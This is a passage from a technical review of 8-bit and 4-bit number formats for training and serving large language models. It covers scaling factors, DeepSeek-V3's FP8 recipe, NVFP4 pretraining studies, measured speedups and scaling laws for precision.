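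*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes two ways to choose the scaling factor. Delayed scaling uses the largest values from earlier training steps, which saves a pass over the data but can miss a sudden jump. Just-in-time scaling measures the current values before scaling them.

Developers also have to decide how many numbers share a factor. A factor can apply to a whole tensor (a table of numbers, such as one layer's activations), one row (a single token's activations) or a small block. Suppose a tensor contains the values 0.008, 0.013, 0.025 and 0.04, and an outlier of 4,480. A tensor-wide factor has to be 448 / 4,480 = 0.1 to fit the outlier into E4M3. The value 0.008 becomes 0.0008, which rounds to zero. If each block of 128 neighbouring numbers has its own factor and the outlier is in another block, the factor for a block whose largest value is 0.04 is 448 / 0.04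 = 11,200.

| Original value | Result with the tensor-wide factor | Result with the block's own factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0 | 0.0079 |
| 0.013 | 0.0195 | 0.0129 |
| 0.025 | 0.0195 | 0.0257 |
| 0.04 | 0.0391 | 0.04 |

With the tensor-wide factor, one value rounds to zero and two others round to the same number, while the block factor keeps every error below 3%. Only an extreme outlier does this much damage, because E4M3 keeps its full precision down to 1/28,672 of the largest value. An outlier of 40 would have been harmless here.

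With row factors, the outlier would affect all of its own token's activations, which can number in the thousands, but no other token's. With blocks of 128, it affects at most 127 other numbers.

Smaller blocks make the arithmetic more complicated, though. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a long sum of products, and with block factors it becomes

output = Σ over blocks [ (sum of the block's products) / (activation factor × weight factor) ]

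Scaling factors for a whole tensor or row stay the same throughout the sum, so the GPU can divide by them once at the end. With separate factors for each block of 128, the GPU has to apply 56 pairs of factors for a sum of 7,168 products, which Hopper's Tensor Cores can't do themselves.

### From simulation to DeepSeek-V3

The 2022 evidence for FP8 training came from simulation. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded the inputs of each matrix multiplication to FP8 values, did the arithmetic in a wider format, and kept the training settings of the 16-bit runs. A GPT-style model with 22 billion weights reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 7.24, against 7.21 in 16 bits. With 175 billion weights, the figures were 6.68 and 6.65, measured three-quarters of the way through training because the 16-bit run hadn't finished. These are good results, but a simulation can't measure speed,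 and this one didn't reproduce the low precision at which Hopper adds FP8 products.

Over two years passed before anyone published a large open model trained in FP8, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). That model was DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

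DeepSeek used one scaling factor for each 1 × 128 tile of activations, all from a single token, and one for each 128 × 128 block of weights. The software computed every factor from the current values. With these small groups, E4M3 had enough range for gradients too, so DeepSeek used it throughout, which gave the backward pass one more bit of precision than E5M2. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) notes that earlier recipes had used no scaling finer than one factor per row and had kept E5M2 for gradients.

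The same blocks helped DeepSeek work around Hopper's imprecise FP8 sums. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with 4,096 products per output, the largest error was nearly 2%. In the workaround, the Tensor Cores add up 128 products, which takes four instructions. The ordinary cores then apply the factors to this partial sum and add it to a running total in FP32. Two groups of threads take turns, so one can use the Tensor Cores while the other does the additions.

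DeepSeek used FP8 for the large matrix multiplications of the linear layers, in both passes, and kept more precision where errors do more harm or the savings are small:

| Part of the training run | Format |
|---|---|
| Linear layers' matrix multiplications | FP8 |
| Attention, normalisation, embeddings, output layer, choice of experts | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master weights and accumulated gradients | FP32 |
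| The optimiser's running averages | BF16 |
| Most activations saved for the linear layers' backward pass | FP8 |
| Saved inputs of the linear layer after attention | A custom 12-bit format |
| Activations sent to experts on other GPUs | FP8 |
| Results that the experts send back | BF16 |

To check the recipe, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion weights and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and was trained on around 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. It reported no such comparison for the full model. The indirect evidence there is that the run finished and produced a strong model.

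When DeepSeek used 128 × 128 blocks for the activation gradients as well, the smaller model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients differ too much between tokens for 128 tokens to share a scaling factor.

### Failures in long runs

In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) found FP8 instabilities that shorter training runs had not revealed. They trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as earlier FP8 studies, and traced the instabilities to SwiGLU. This step, used in most recent language models, computes two numbers from the same input, passes one through a smooth switch, and multiplies the results. During long training, the weights behind the two numbers gradually align. The output then grows roughly with the square of the input, as *PowLU* (2026) also points out. Without scaling, an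 input of 22 would give about 484, which is above E4M3's maximum.

Fishman and colleagues fixed this with a modified version, Smooth-SwiGLU, and their model with seven billion weights matched BF16. *PowLU* replaces the function with one that grows more slowly, and its developers tested it on models with up to 124 billion weights. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek instead clamps one of SwiGLU's two factors to between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10. It had traced sudden jumps in the loss to outliers in the expert layers, though it doesn't blame FP8 for them.

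Training of *Apertus* (2025), an open model with eight billion weights, switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Throughput rose by 26.3% and the loss by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens the loss rose much further, so training returned to an earlier checkpoint and finished without FP8. Later work by the same team moved the normalisation steps, which reduced outliers enough to run even attention in FP8.

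Outliers also grew from layer to layer in early experiments for Ling 2.0, a family of open models with up to a trillion weights. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes two precautions. The model normalises the queries and keys compared in attention, and the training software continuously checks how many numbers round to zero and how much rounding distorts the rest. With DeepSeek's tile and block sizes, the largest model's FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of its BF16 loss over 900 billion tokens.

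*μnit Scaling* (2025) avoids measured factors. It designs the model so its numbers stay close to 1 in size, and multiplies each hidden linear layer by a constant, 1 / √(number of inputs). Models with up to 13 billion weights trained well in FP8 this way, while a standard 13-billion-weight model failed to converge properly.

*To FP8 and Back Again* takes the complexity of DeepSeek's recipe as a sign that earlier FP8 methods weren't stable enough to save money. That seems right for 2024. The paper also warns that new recipes may work only on the models they were tuned on, and the *Apertus* failure supports this. Matching BF16 over a few hundred billion tokens is weak evidence that a recipe will match it in a run 20 times as long.

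### How much faster training gets

Large matrix multiplications can get nearly the full speedup from FP8. In *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026), multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices on AMD's MI300A kept practically all of the speedup that the hardware's FP8 instructions offer. FlashAttention-3 gains less on the H100, partly because it also has to compute exponentials. Its best forward pass there is about 1.6 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16.

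Whole training runs gain much less. The MI300A completed a training step only 1.15 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) converted all 218 eligible linear layers of a robot-control model to FP8 and gained 13.4%.

| Study | Model | Throughput gain over BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishman and colleagues | 7 billion weights, on Intel chips | up to about 34% |
| *μnit Scaling* | 1 to 13 billion weights | 25–33% |
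| *Apertus* | 8 billion weights | 26% |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 1 trillion weights, mixture of experts | about 15% |
| *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution* | Untuned recipe, on an AMD chip | 15% |
| *LoongForge-Embodied* | Robot-control model | 13% |

FP8 speeds up only part of each step and adds the work of converting numbers to FP8. If the linear layers take 60% of the step time in BF16, doubling their speed cuts the step time by 30%. If conversion adds 10% of the original time, the step takes 80% as long as it did in BF16, a speedup of 1.25 times.

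Conversion is slow mainly because it moves data. In DeepSeek's account, a Hopper GPU reads an activation from HBM in BF16, writes it back in FP8, and reads it again for the multiplication. That moves four bytes per number, twice as many as reading the BF16 value directly. The backward pass needs the activations in tiles that run the other way, so the GPU has to expand them, transpose them and round them to FP8 again. DeepSeek suggested that future chips convert numbers while the TMA copies them. On the MI300A, FP8 training launched 1.65 times as many GPU programs per step as BF16 training, largely for conversions. Its loss was up to 36% higher because the researchers hadn't tuned the recipe, so the faster steps didn't necessarily make the model learn faster.

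Attention usually stays in 16 bits, and converting it to FP8 brings little gain. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) trained a model on B200s with attention in MXFP8, a version of FP8 with hardware support for block scaling factors. Throughput was only 4.9% higher than with BF16 attention, and peak memory use was 5.2% lower. The standard MXFP8 software also let later tokens affect the results for earlier ones, probably because tokens in the same block shared a scaling factor. This is a serious flaw in a model that learns by predicting the next token, and the paper's version removes it.

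Communication limits the gain from FP8 in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3's training spent about as much time sending data between GPUs as computing, before DeepSeek overlapped the two. FP8 halves the data sent to the experts, but their results return in BF16. The round trip therefore takes three bytes per activation instead of four, or 25% less data, while the arithmetic gets up to twice as fast. Faster arithmetic also leaves less computing time to overlap with communication.

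### Inference

Generating text benefits more directly, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. For Llama 2-13B on an H100 with 8,192 tokens of text, 16-bit weights and a 16-bit KV cache limit one user to about 100 tokens a second. Storing the weights in FP8 shrinks them from 26 GB to 13 GB and raises the limit to 170. Storing the cache in FP8 as well raises the limit to 205. The smaller cache also leaves memory for more users.

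*DeepSeek-V4* uses BF16 for the parts of its cache that encode token positions and FP8 for the rest, which nearly halves the cache's size. Together with other changes, this reduces the cache for a million-token text to about 2% of the space that a common 16-bit design would need. Most of that reduction comes from storing fewer entries.

8-bit integers (INT8) were already common for inference, so FP8 was not the obvious choice at first. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimated that FP8 arithmetic units are 50 to 180% less efficient than INT8 ones, and found INT8 more accurate for most well-behaved networks. But INT8 spaces its values evenly, so an outlier makes every step larger, and language models have many outliers. In tests by Micikevicius and colleagues, converting a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights to INT8 raised its perplexity from 8.51 to 10.29,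 while FP8 gave 8.41. Better INT8 methods can close much of this gap with extra work. A model trained in FP8 can also run in FP8 without conversion.

FP8's speedup shrinks when the matrices are small. On the MI300A, inference lost much of that speedup because starting each small multiplication took a large share of the time.

### What is left

By 2026, FP8 training was well established among open models but far from universal. DeepSeek-V3 and every Ling 2.0 model used it, and DeepSeek built V4's training software on V3's, but Llama 3 and *Apertus* used BF16. Closed developers rarely disclose their number formats, so the share of frontier training that uses FP8 is unknown. Most of these developers have had suitable hardware for years and a published recipe since 2024, so it would be surprising if they did not use FP8.

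The doubled peak is a one-off, as Dettmers says, but training runs have so far gained only about 13 to 34% from it. Better software and hardware can recover some of the rest. If FP8 covered 80% of a step and conversions took no time, the speedup would be 1.67 times, compared with 1.25 in the example above. Blackwell already removes two obstacles DeepSeek faced, because its Tensor Cores add FP8 products more precisely and apply block factors themselves.

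A better 8-bit format might also improve accuracy. DeepSeek tried one that spaces its values logarithmically, and models with about seven billion weights were more accurate when trained with it than with E4M3 or E5M2. DeepSeek didn't adopt it because converting numbers to and from the format during communication added 50 to 100% overhead on Hopper.

Chips can keep getting faster at FP8 even after every developer has switched to it. Rubin's dense FP8 peak is 8.8 times the H100's, and none of that increase comes from using fewer bits. Developers who already use FP8 can gain more from the number format only by using fewer than eight bits. DeepSeek has begun to do this by storing V4's expert weights in four bits.

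## Four-bit arithmetic (FP4)

Four bits allow only 16 codes. FP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, a layout called E2M1. Two of the codes mean zero, which leaves 15 distinct values:

0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6

The gaps between FP4 values are wide. Rounding 5 gives a 20% error in either direction, while E4M3 can store it exactly. The range is also narrow: the largest value is only 12 times the smallest positive one. FP8 often works with one scaling factor for 128 numbers or even a whole tensor, but FP4 needs a separate factor for each small group of numbers.

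### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Blackwell supports two versions of FP4, which use the same 15 values but scale them differently. In MXFP4, an open industry standard, 32 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit factor that can only be a power of two, so each number takes an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, only 16 numbers share an 8-bit E4M3 factor, so the average is 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits. NVFP4 also has one FP32 factor for the whole tensor, which keeps the block factors within E4M3's limited range.

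Suppose a block contains 3.4, 2.1, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and its other numbers are smaller than 3.4. The ideal factor is 3.4 / 6 = 0.567, which would put the largest number exactly at FP4's maximum. MXFP4 has to round this up to 1. NVFP4, with a tensor factor of 1, rounds it to 0.5625. The software divides each number by the factor and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value. Multiplying by the factor again gives these results:

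| Original | MXFP4 | Error | NVFP4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 3.375 | 0.025 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.125 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.563 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.281 | 0.081 |
| Average | | 0.2 | | 0.094 |

NVFP4's average error is less than half of MXFP4's, although MXFP4 is closer for 2.1. The example is nearly the worst case for MXFP4, because rounding the factor up leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. If the largest number were exactly 3 or 6, the two formats would give the same results. MXFP4 could also round the factor down to 0.5, which would represent the small numbers more accurately but reduce everything above 3 to 3.

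NVFP4 represents numbers near a block's maximum poorly. When the largest number in a block is scaled to 6, the next value down is 4, so the format can't represent anything between 67% and 100% of the maximum. *Four Over Six* (2025) proposes scaling some blocks to a maximum of 4 instead, so that the value 3 represents 75% of the maximum. The software picks whichever scaling suits the block.

### What the B300 gave up

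Blackwell's Tensor Cores apply the scale factors directly, as they do for block-scaled FP8. The table lists peak dense throughput in PFLOP/s. The B200 and B300 figures are for eight-GPU servers.

| | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B300 (2025) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 on the B200 and three times as fast on the B300. Blackwell also supports 6-bit numbers, but they run no faster than FP8 and so save only memory.

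NVIDIA made the B300 faster at FP4 by further cutting back 64-bit arithmetic. Its specifications show 64-bit speed falling from about 37 TFLOP/s on the B200 to just over 1 TFLOP/s on the B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed doubled every 2 to 3.8 years, depending on the type of GPU, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years.

### Running models in four bits

Developers were storing model weights as 4-bit integers before any GPU had FP4 arithmetic. The chip expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying, so 4-bit storage speeds up decode but not the arithmetic. In the example of Llama 2-13B on an H100 with 8,192 tokens of text, storing weights and cache in FP8 allows one user up to 205 tokens a second. Reducing the weights to 4.5 bits each raises that limit to about 314.

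FP4 Tensor Cores can also speed up prefill and large batches, but only if the activations are in four bits too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that converting the activations can cancel much of the speedup, as it does in FP8. Fast software therefore converts them as part of the multiplication.

Large models tolerate conversion to FP4 fairly well. When NVIDIA converted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to NVFP4 without retraining, its score fell from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 81 to 80 on the science questions of GPQA. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 89 to 91.

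Agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) are a harder test, because an early mistake can ruin the later steps. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the BF16 and NVFP4 versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super. Both solved 52.2% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. The NVFP4 version lost about a tenth of its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, falling from 24.4% to 22.1%, but it rose from 17.2% to 19.1% on the office tasks of GDPval. Task length doesn't seem to explain the Terminal-Bench loss, since accuracy didn't change on BrowseComp, where the model writes about twice as many tokens per task.

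Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy through quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while the optimiser updates a more precise master copy. The model learns to compensate for the rounding. Distillation is a variant in which the four-bit model learns to match the outputs of the original. NVIDIA (2026) used distillation to make the four-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

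Some developers now release their models in four bits from the start. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the experts hold over 90% of the weights, and OpenAI trained them to run in MXFP4. The experts in the 120-billion-weight version take about 57 GB in MXFP4, compared with at least 216 GB at 16 bits, so the model fits on one 80 GB GPU. DeepSeek did something similar with the experts of V4, as Huang and colleagues describe. A "four-bit" model usually contains several formats, though. For example, NVIDIA says its NVFP4 release of Nemotron 3 Ultra stores different layers at different precisions.

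### The KV cache and attention

An NVFP4 cache is 44% smaller than an FP8 one, and NVIDIA reports an accuracy loss of under 1%. In the Llama 2-13B example, it would raise the limit from 314 to about 364 tokens a second. But unlike the fixed weights, the cache grows with every token, and the GPU has to convert its numbers as it rereads them, which can cancel the gain in speed. When Huang and colleagues stored the cache of their video model LongLive-2.0 in NVFP4, peak memory fell from 29.7 to 19.4 GB, but output slowed from 32.0 to 29.7 frames a second. They report a conversion overhead of under 2%, which explains only part of that 7% slowdown.

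Keys also tend to contain large constant offsets, which waste FP4's few values. A common remedy is to subtract the average key from all the keys before rounding. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift.

Softmax's proportions are harder to store because they lie between 0 and 1 and most are close to 0. An NVFP4 block's factor is its largest number divided by 6, stored in E4M3. E4M3 loses precision below 0.0156, so any block whose largest proportion is under about 0.09 gets an imprecise factor. SageAttention3, a program for attention in NVFP4, first scales up each row of proportions so that the largest becomes 448 × 6 = 2,688, which uses E4M3's whole range. According to Huang and colleagues, this raised the similarity between the rounded and exact proportions from 93.3% to 99.5%. SageAttention3 ran about five times as fast as the best 16-bit attention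 program on a gaming GPU, the RTX 5090. Huang and colleagues still consider four-bit attention riskier than four-bit linear layers.

### NVIDIA's pretraining study

Training is harder, because small errors can accumulate over millions of steps. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once mostly in NVFP4. Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications: one in the forward pass, one for the gradients of its inputs and one for the gradients of its weights. NVIDIA ran all three in FP4 in most layers and used four techniques to keep training stable.

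One technique was to keep some layers in BF16. The last few layers mattered most, because rounding distorted their weight gradients more than those of other layers. Later tests suggested that four BF16 blocks at the end would have been enough, instead of the ten the researchers used.

A random Hadamard transform spreads out extreme values. It flips the signs of some numbers at random, then replaces each group of 16 with sums and differences of the whole group. In a group of four, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). In a group of 16, a lone outlier shrinks to a quarter of its size. Applying the transform H to one matrix and its inverse to the other doesn't change their product:

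(A × H) × (Hᵀ × B) = A × B

The researchers used it only for the weight gradients, because it made results worse elsewhere.

Stochastic rounding keeps the gradients correct on average, and it also helps in BF16. In FP4, it rounds 0.1 to 0.5 one time in five and to 0 otherwise, while ordinary rounding always gives 0. Training diverged when stochastic rounding was used on weights or activations, because its individual errors are larger than those of ordinary rounding.

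The fourth technique is two-dimensional scaling, which gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale factor. If each row of 16 weights had its own factor instead, the backward pass would group the weights differently from the forward pass, because it uses the transposed weight matrix. The same weight could then round to two different values, and the gradients would be those of a slightly different model.

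The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training, and the gap grew to just over 1.5% near the end. Test scores moved in both directions:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 81.87 | 85.53 |
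| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 83.83 | 83.09 |

The researchers suspect that noise explains the lower programming scores. That is plausible, since scores on GSM8K and MGSM rose by about as much, and nobody expects rounding to improve mathematics. But both programming scores fell, and one run per format is too few to rule out a real loss.

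Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the loss gap. Most of the gap came from the forward pass. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the total computation in BF16.

In a separate test on a model with eight billion weights, training with MXFP4 took 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion. The two formats run equally fast on Blackwell, so reaching that loss would take 36% longer with MXFP4.

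### Newer recipes

Researchers outside NVIDIA have since improved the method. Quartet (2025), which uses MXFP4, treats forward-pass errors as reducing the model's effective size and biased gradients as making its training data less useful. Its successor, Quartet II, replaces stochastic rounding with random rotations and a small correction to each block's scale factor. This keeps gradients correct on average, with less error in each number.

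*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, by researchers from NVIDIA, Red Hat and the Austrian institute behind Quartet, combines this idea with NVIDIA's high-precision layers and the scaling from *Four Over Six*. After 1 trillion training tokens, the combined recipe's loss was less than 1.2% above BF16's on an 8-billion-weight model and less than 0.81% above it on a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. With NVIDIA's original recipe, these gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger.

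The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. This casts doubt on much of the academic work. *TetraJet-v2* (2025), for example, trained models with at most about 370 million weights (not counting embeddings) on up to 212 billion tokens.

The same caution applies to a promising result from AMD. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 3.335 for a 20-billion-weight model, compared with 3.328 in BF16. A weight near the boundary between two FP4 values can flip between them while its master copy barely moves. Every 200 steps, the training software finds such weights and moves their master copies to the nearest FP4 value. This cut the extra steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. But the run used only about 2 billion tokens and simulated FP4 on chips that don't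 support it, so any speedup is untested.

### Production models

The largest public test of FP4 training so far is Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights per token. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, with all three multiplications in NVFP4. The last 15% of the network, the attention projections, the embeddings and several smaller parts stayed in higher precision, so mainly the experts used FP4.

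A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This probably understates how much FP4 raises the loss, because a short stretch of BF16 may not undo all the effects of training on trillions of tokens in FP4. The gap from the last copy shrank to 0.03%, but only because training had begun to diverge in both formats. FP4 doesn't seem to have caused the divergence, since switching to BF16 didn't stop it.

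Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, chose a more cautious recipe for Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion weights that uses 17 billion per token (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The company's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* reports that training used NVFP4 only in the forward pass of the expert layers and MXFP8 in the backward pass. Random errors in the backward pass average out over many tokens, but a consistent bias accumulates. The company used the same formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, so the finished model needed no conversion.

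FP4 may suit reinforcement learning particularly well because generating answers takes much of the training time. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) tested it on a 30-billion-weight model with eight B200s. NVFP4 sped up answer generation, and the model's rewards rose about as quickly as in BF16.

### How much training has sped up

Thinking Machines Lab measured a speedup of 8% in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning over training entirely in MXFP8. The chip does FP4 arithmetic three times as fast as FP8, but the pretraining gain is much smaller, partly because the forward pass is only a third of the matrix arithmetic. Even if that arithmetic took up all the training time and every forward multiplication used FP4, the total time would fall by only 22%, a speedup of 1.29 times. Communication between GPUs became a bottleneck once the arithmetic was faster,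 so the company also had to compress the data sent between them.

Using FP4 in the backward pass as well can save more time. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on up to 160 billion tokens and compared several methods on the same type of GPU.

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup | Final loss relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
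| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | – |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's software, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | +0.87% |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's software in every block | 27,600 | 1.47 | +1.34% |
| MXFP4 with Hu's software | 37,200 | 1.98 | +2.11% |

Much of the difference in speed comes from the work around each multiplication. The GPU has to find the scaling factors, pack the numbers and prepare separate versions for the forward and backward passes. NVFP4 adds a delay because its tensor factor depends on the largest number in the whole tensor, so the GPU can't finish any block until it has checked all of them. Hu's software does most of this work in the same program that produces the numbers, which avoids extra reads and writes to HBM.

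The nearly twofold speedup may not all come from FP4, though. Hu's figures imply that the BF16 run used only about 44% of the GPU's BF16 peak, so better software might have sped up that run too. The fastest method also had the worst loss. Huang and colleagues measured a similar 1.87-fold speedup over BF16 when training their five-billion-weight video model, with the time per step falling from 1,197 to 640 seconds.

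They also cite a 1.9-fold speedup over FP8 for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, but they describe only their inference comparison as using the same hardware. On a B200, where FP4 is twice as fast as FP8, a 1.9-fold speedup would require matrix multiplication to take 95% of the FP8 training time and conversion to add no time. The speedup would be more plausible on a B300, where 71% would be enough, or if the FP4 run used faster chips than the FP8 run.

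### A gain that was still mostly unused

Of Dettmers's six features, FP4 had delivered the least of its potential when he published his argument in December 2025. Earlier that year, NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* described four-bit training as "still in the research phase", and its longest documented run was the one with 12 billion weights. Within a year, developers had trained two models more than 40 times that size in FP4.

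Frontier training has probably moved only partly to FP4. NVIDIA's 2025 article names OpenAI, Google Cloud and Mistral among the organisations it was working with on NVFP4 training, but that doesn't mean they used it to train a flagship model. The companies with the strongest models haven't disclosed which number formats they train in.

The remaining gain in training is worthwhile but limited. If the suitable layers take 60% of the time in FP8, running all their arithmetic in FP4 would make training at most 1.67 times as fast on a B300 and 1.43 times as fast on Rubin, where FP4 is again only twice as fast as FP8. Time spent on conversion would reduce both figures. Any loss of accuracy would also offset the gain. If FP4 training needed 5% more steps to reach the same accuracy, that would cancel more than half of an 8% speedup. In inference, developers who already store weights in four bits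 have most of the gain for decode, and the remaining gains are in the cache, attention and prefill.

Dettmers is right that the step from eight bits to four can happen only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", NVIDIA's best-known measure of progress, for comparing older chips in FP16 with newer ones in FP4. They calculate that mixing formats this way nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement, and they don't expect gains from shorter numbers to continue. As with FP8, though, chips can still get faster at the same format. In rack systems, Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 3.5 times the B200's.

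## Whether number formats can go below four bits

Going from FP32 to FP4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. Number formats therefore have a hard limit, unlike Tensor Cores or HBM. Dettmers thinks hardware has already reached the useful limit, because hardware makers have adopted the formats and block sizes that his earlier research found best.

The next two halvings would also save less than the earlier ones, because some overhead doesn't shrink with the format. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which adds 0.5 bits to each number. The table applies the same overhead to shorter formats, for a model with 70 billion weights. The last column is the decode limit on an H200 for one user with a short text.

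| Bits per weight | Including scale factor | Scale factor's share | Model size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 11% | 39.4 GB | 122 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 14% | 30.6 GB | 157 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 20% | 21.9 GB | 219 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 33% | 13.1 GB | 366 |

Halving the bit width twice would thus shrink the model threefold instead of fourfold. Larger blocks reduce the overhead but usually make rounding less accurate. Long texts further reduce the benefit of narrower weights. Llama 2-70B's 16-bit cache for 131,072 tokens takes 42.9 GB, so going from 4-bit to 2-bit weights would speed up decoding by only 27%.

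Going below four bits would also save little arithmetic circuitry. An FP4 multiplier already needs only four one-bit products, compared with 121 in FP16, and the circuit that adds up the multipliers' outputs has to stay wide.

### The evidence for four bits

The research that Dettmers cites is about memory. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) asked which model is more accurate when the total number of bits is fixed, such as one with 60 billion four-bit weights or one with 30 billion eight-bit weights. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion weights, from families such as OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2. They rounded the weights of trained models to between three and eight bits, kept the activations in 16 bits, and tested the models on word prediction and common sense.

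For the same total size, accuracy rose as the weights shrank from 16 bits to four, then fell at three. Four bits was best for every model except the largest BLOOM model, which did slightly but not significantly better with three. At three bits, the largest OPT and Pythia models did little better than guessing. Using blocks of 64 weights instead of 1,024 added only 0.24 bits per weight but helped almost as much as going from four bits to five.

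This is strong evidence about storing weights with simple rounding, but it doesn't settle the question for arithmetic, because the GPU still multiplied 16-bit numbers, or for training, because the models were already trained. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer also excluded from their main comparison methods that use sample data to choose how to round. In a side test, one such method, GPTQ, achieved a better perplexity with two bits (9.18) than simple rounding to a 3-bit floating-point format did (9.99). They called research below four bits promising and noted that busy services with large batches would need a separate study using low-precision inputs.

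### Effective parameters

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to such a formula. They fitted it to 465 training runs, mostly of models with 30 to 220 million weights, and checked it on models with up to 1.7 billion weights and 26 billion training tokens. Their formula treats low precision as a reduction in the model's size. A model with N weights performs like a 16-bit model with

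N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

weights, or "effective parameters". P_w, P_a and P_kv are the bits used for weights, activations and the KV cache, and each γ measures how sensitive that part is. The fitted version also has an offset in each exponent. With the published constants, the formula gives these shares of the model's real size:

| Bits | Weights only | Activations only | KV cache only | All three |
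|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93% | 89% | 99.7% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 73% | 98% | 61% |
| 4 | 70% | 33% | 83% | 19% |

A model trained entirely in four bits would need about five times as many weights to match a 16-bit one. If training compute is proportional to the number of bits, the best precision is seven to eight bits, however much compute is available.

The study also found that rounding a finished model does more damage the longer the model was trained. According to the fitted constants, removing one bit multiplies the added loss by 5.4, and training on 100 times as many tokens multiplies it by ten. Beyond some point, extra training makes the rounded model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar result from a separate study by Ouyang and colleagues: rounding does little damage to larger or undertrained models but much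 more to fully trained ones.

This finding makes the 2022 result a weaker guide to current models. BLOOM-176B was trained on only about two tokens per weight, compared with about 2,000 for Llama 3 8B. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in low precision degrade less when rounded further, so developers can avoid some of the damage by training that way from the start.

### Later training laws

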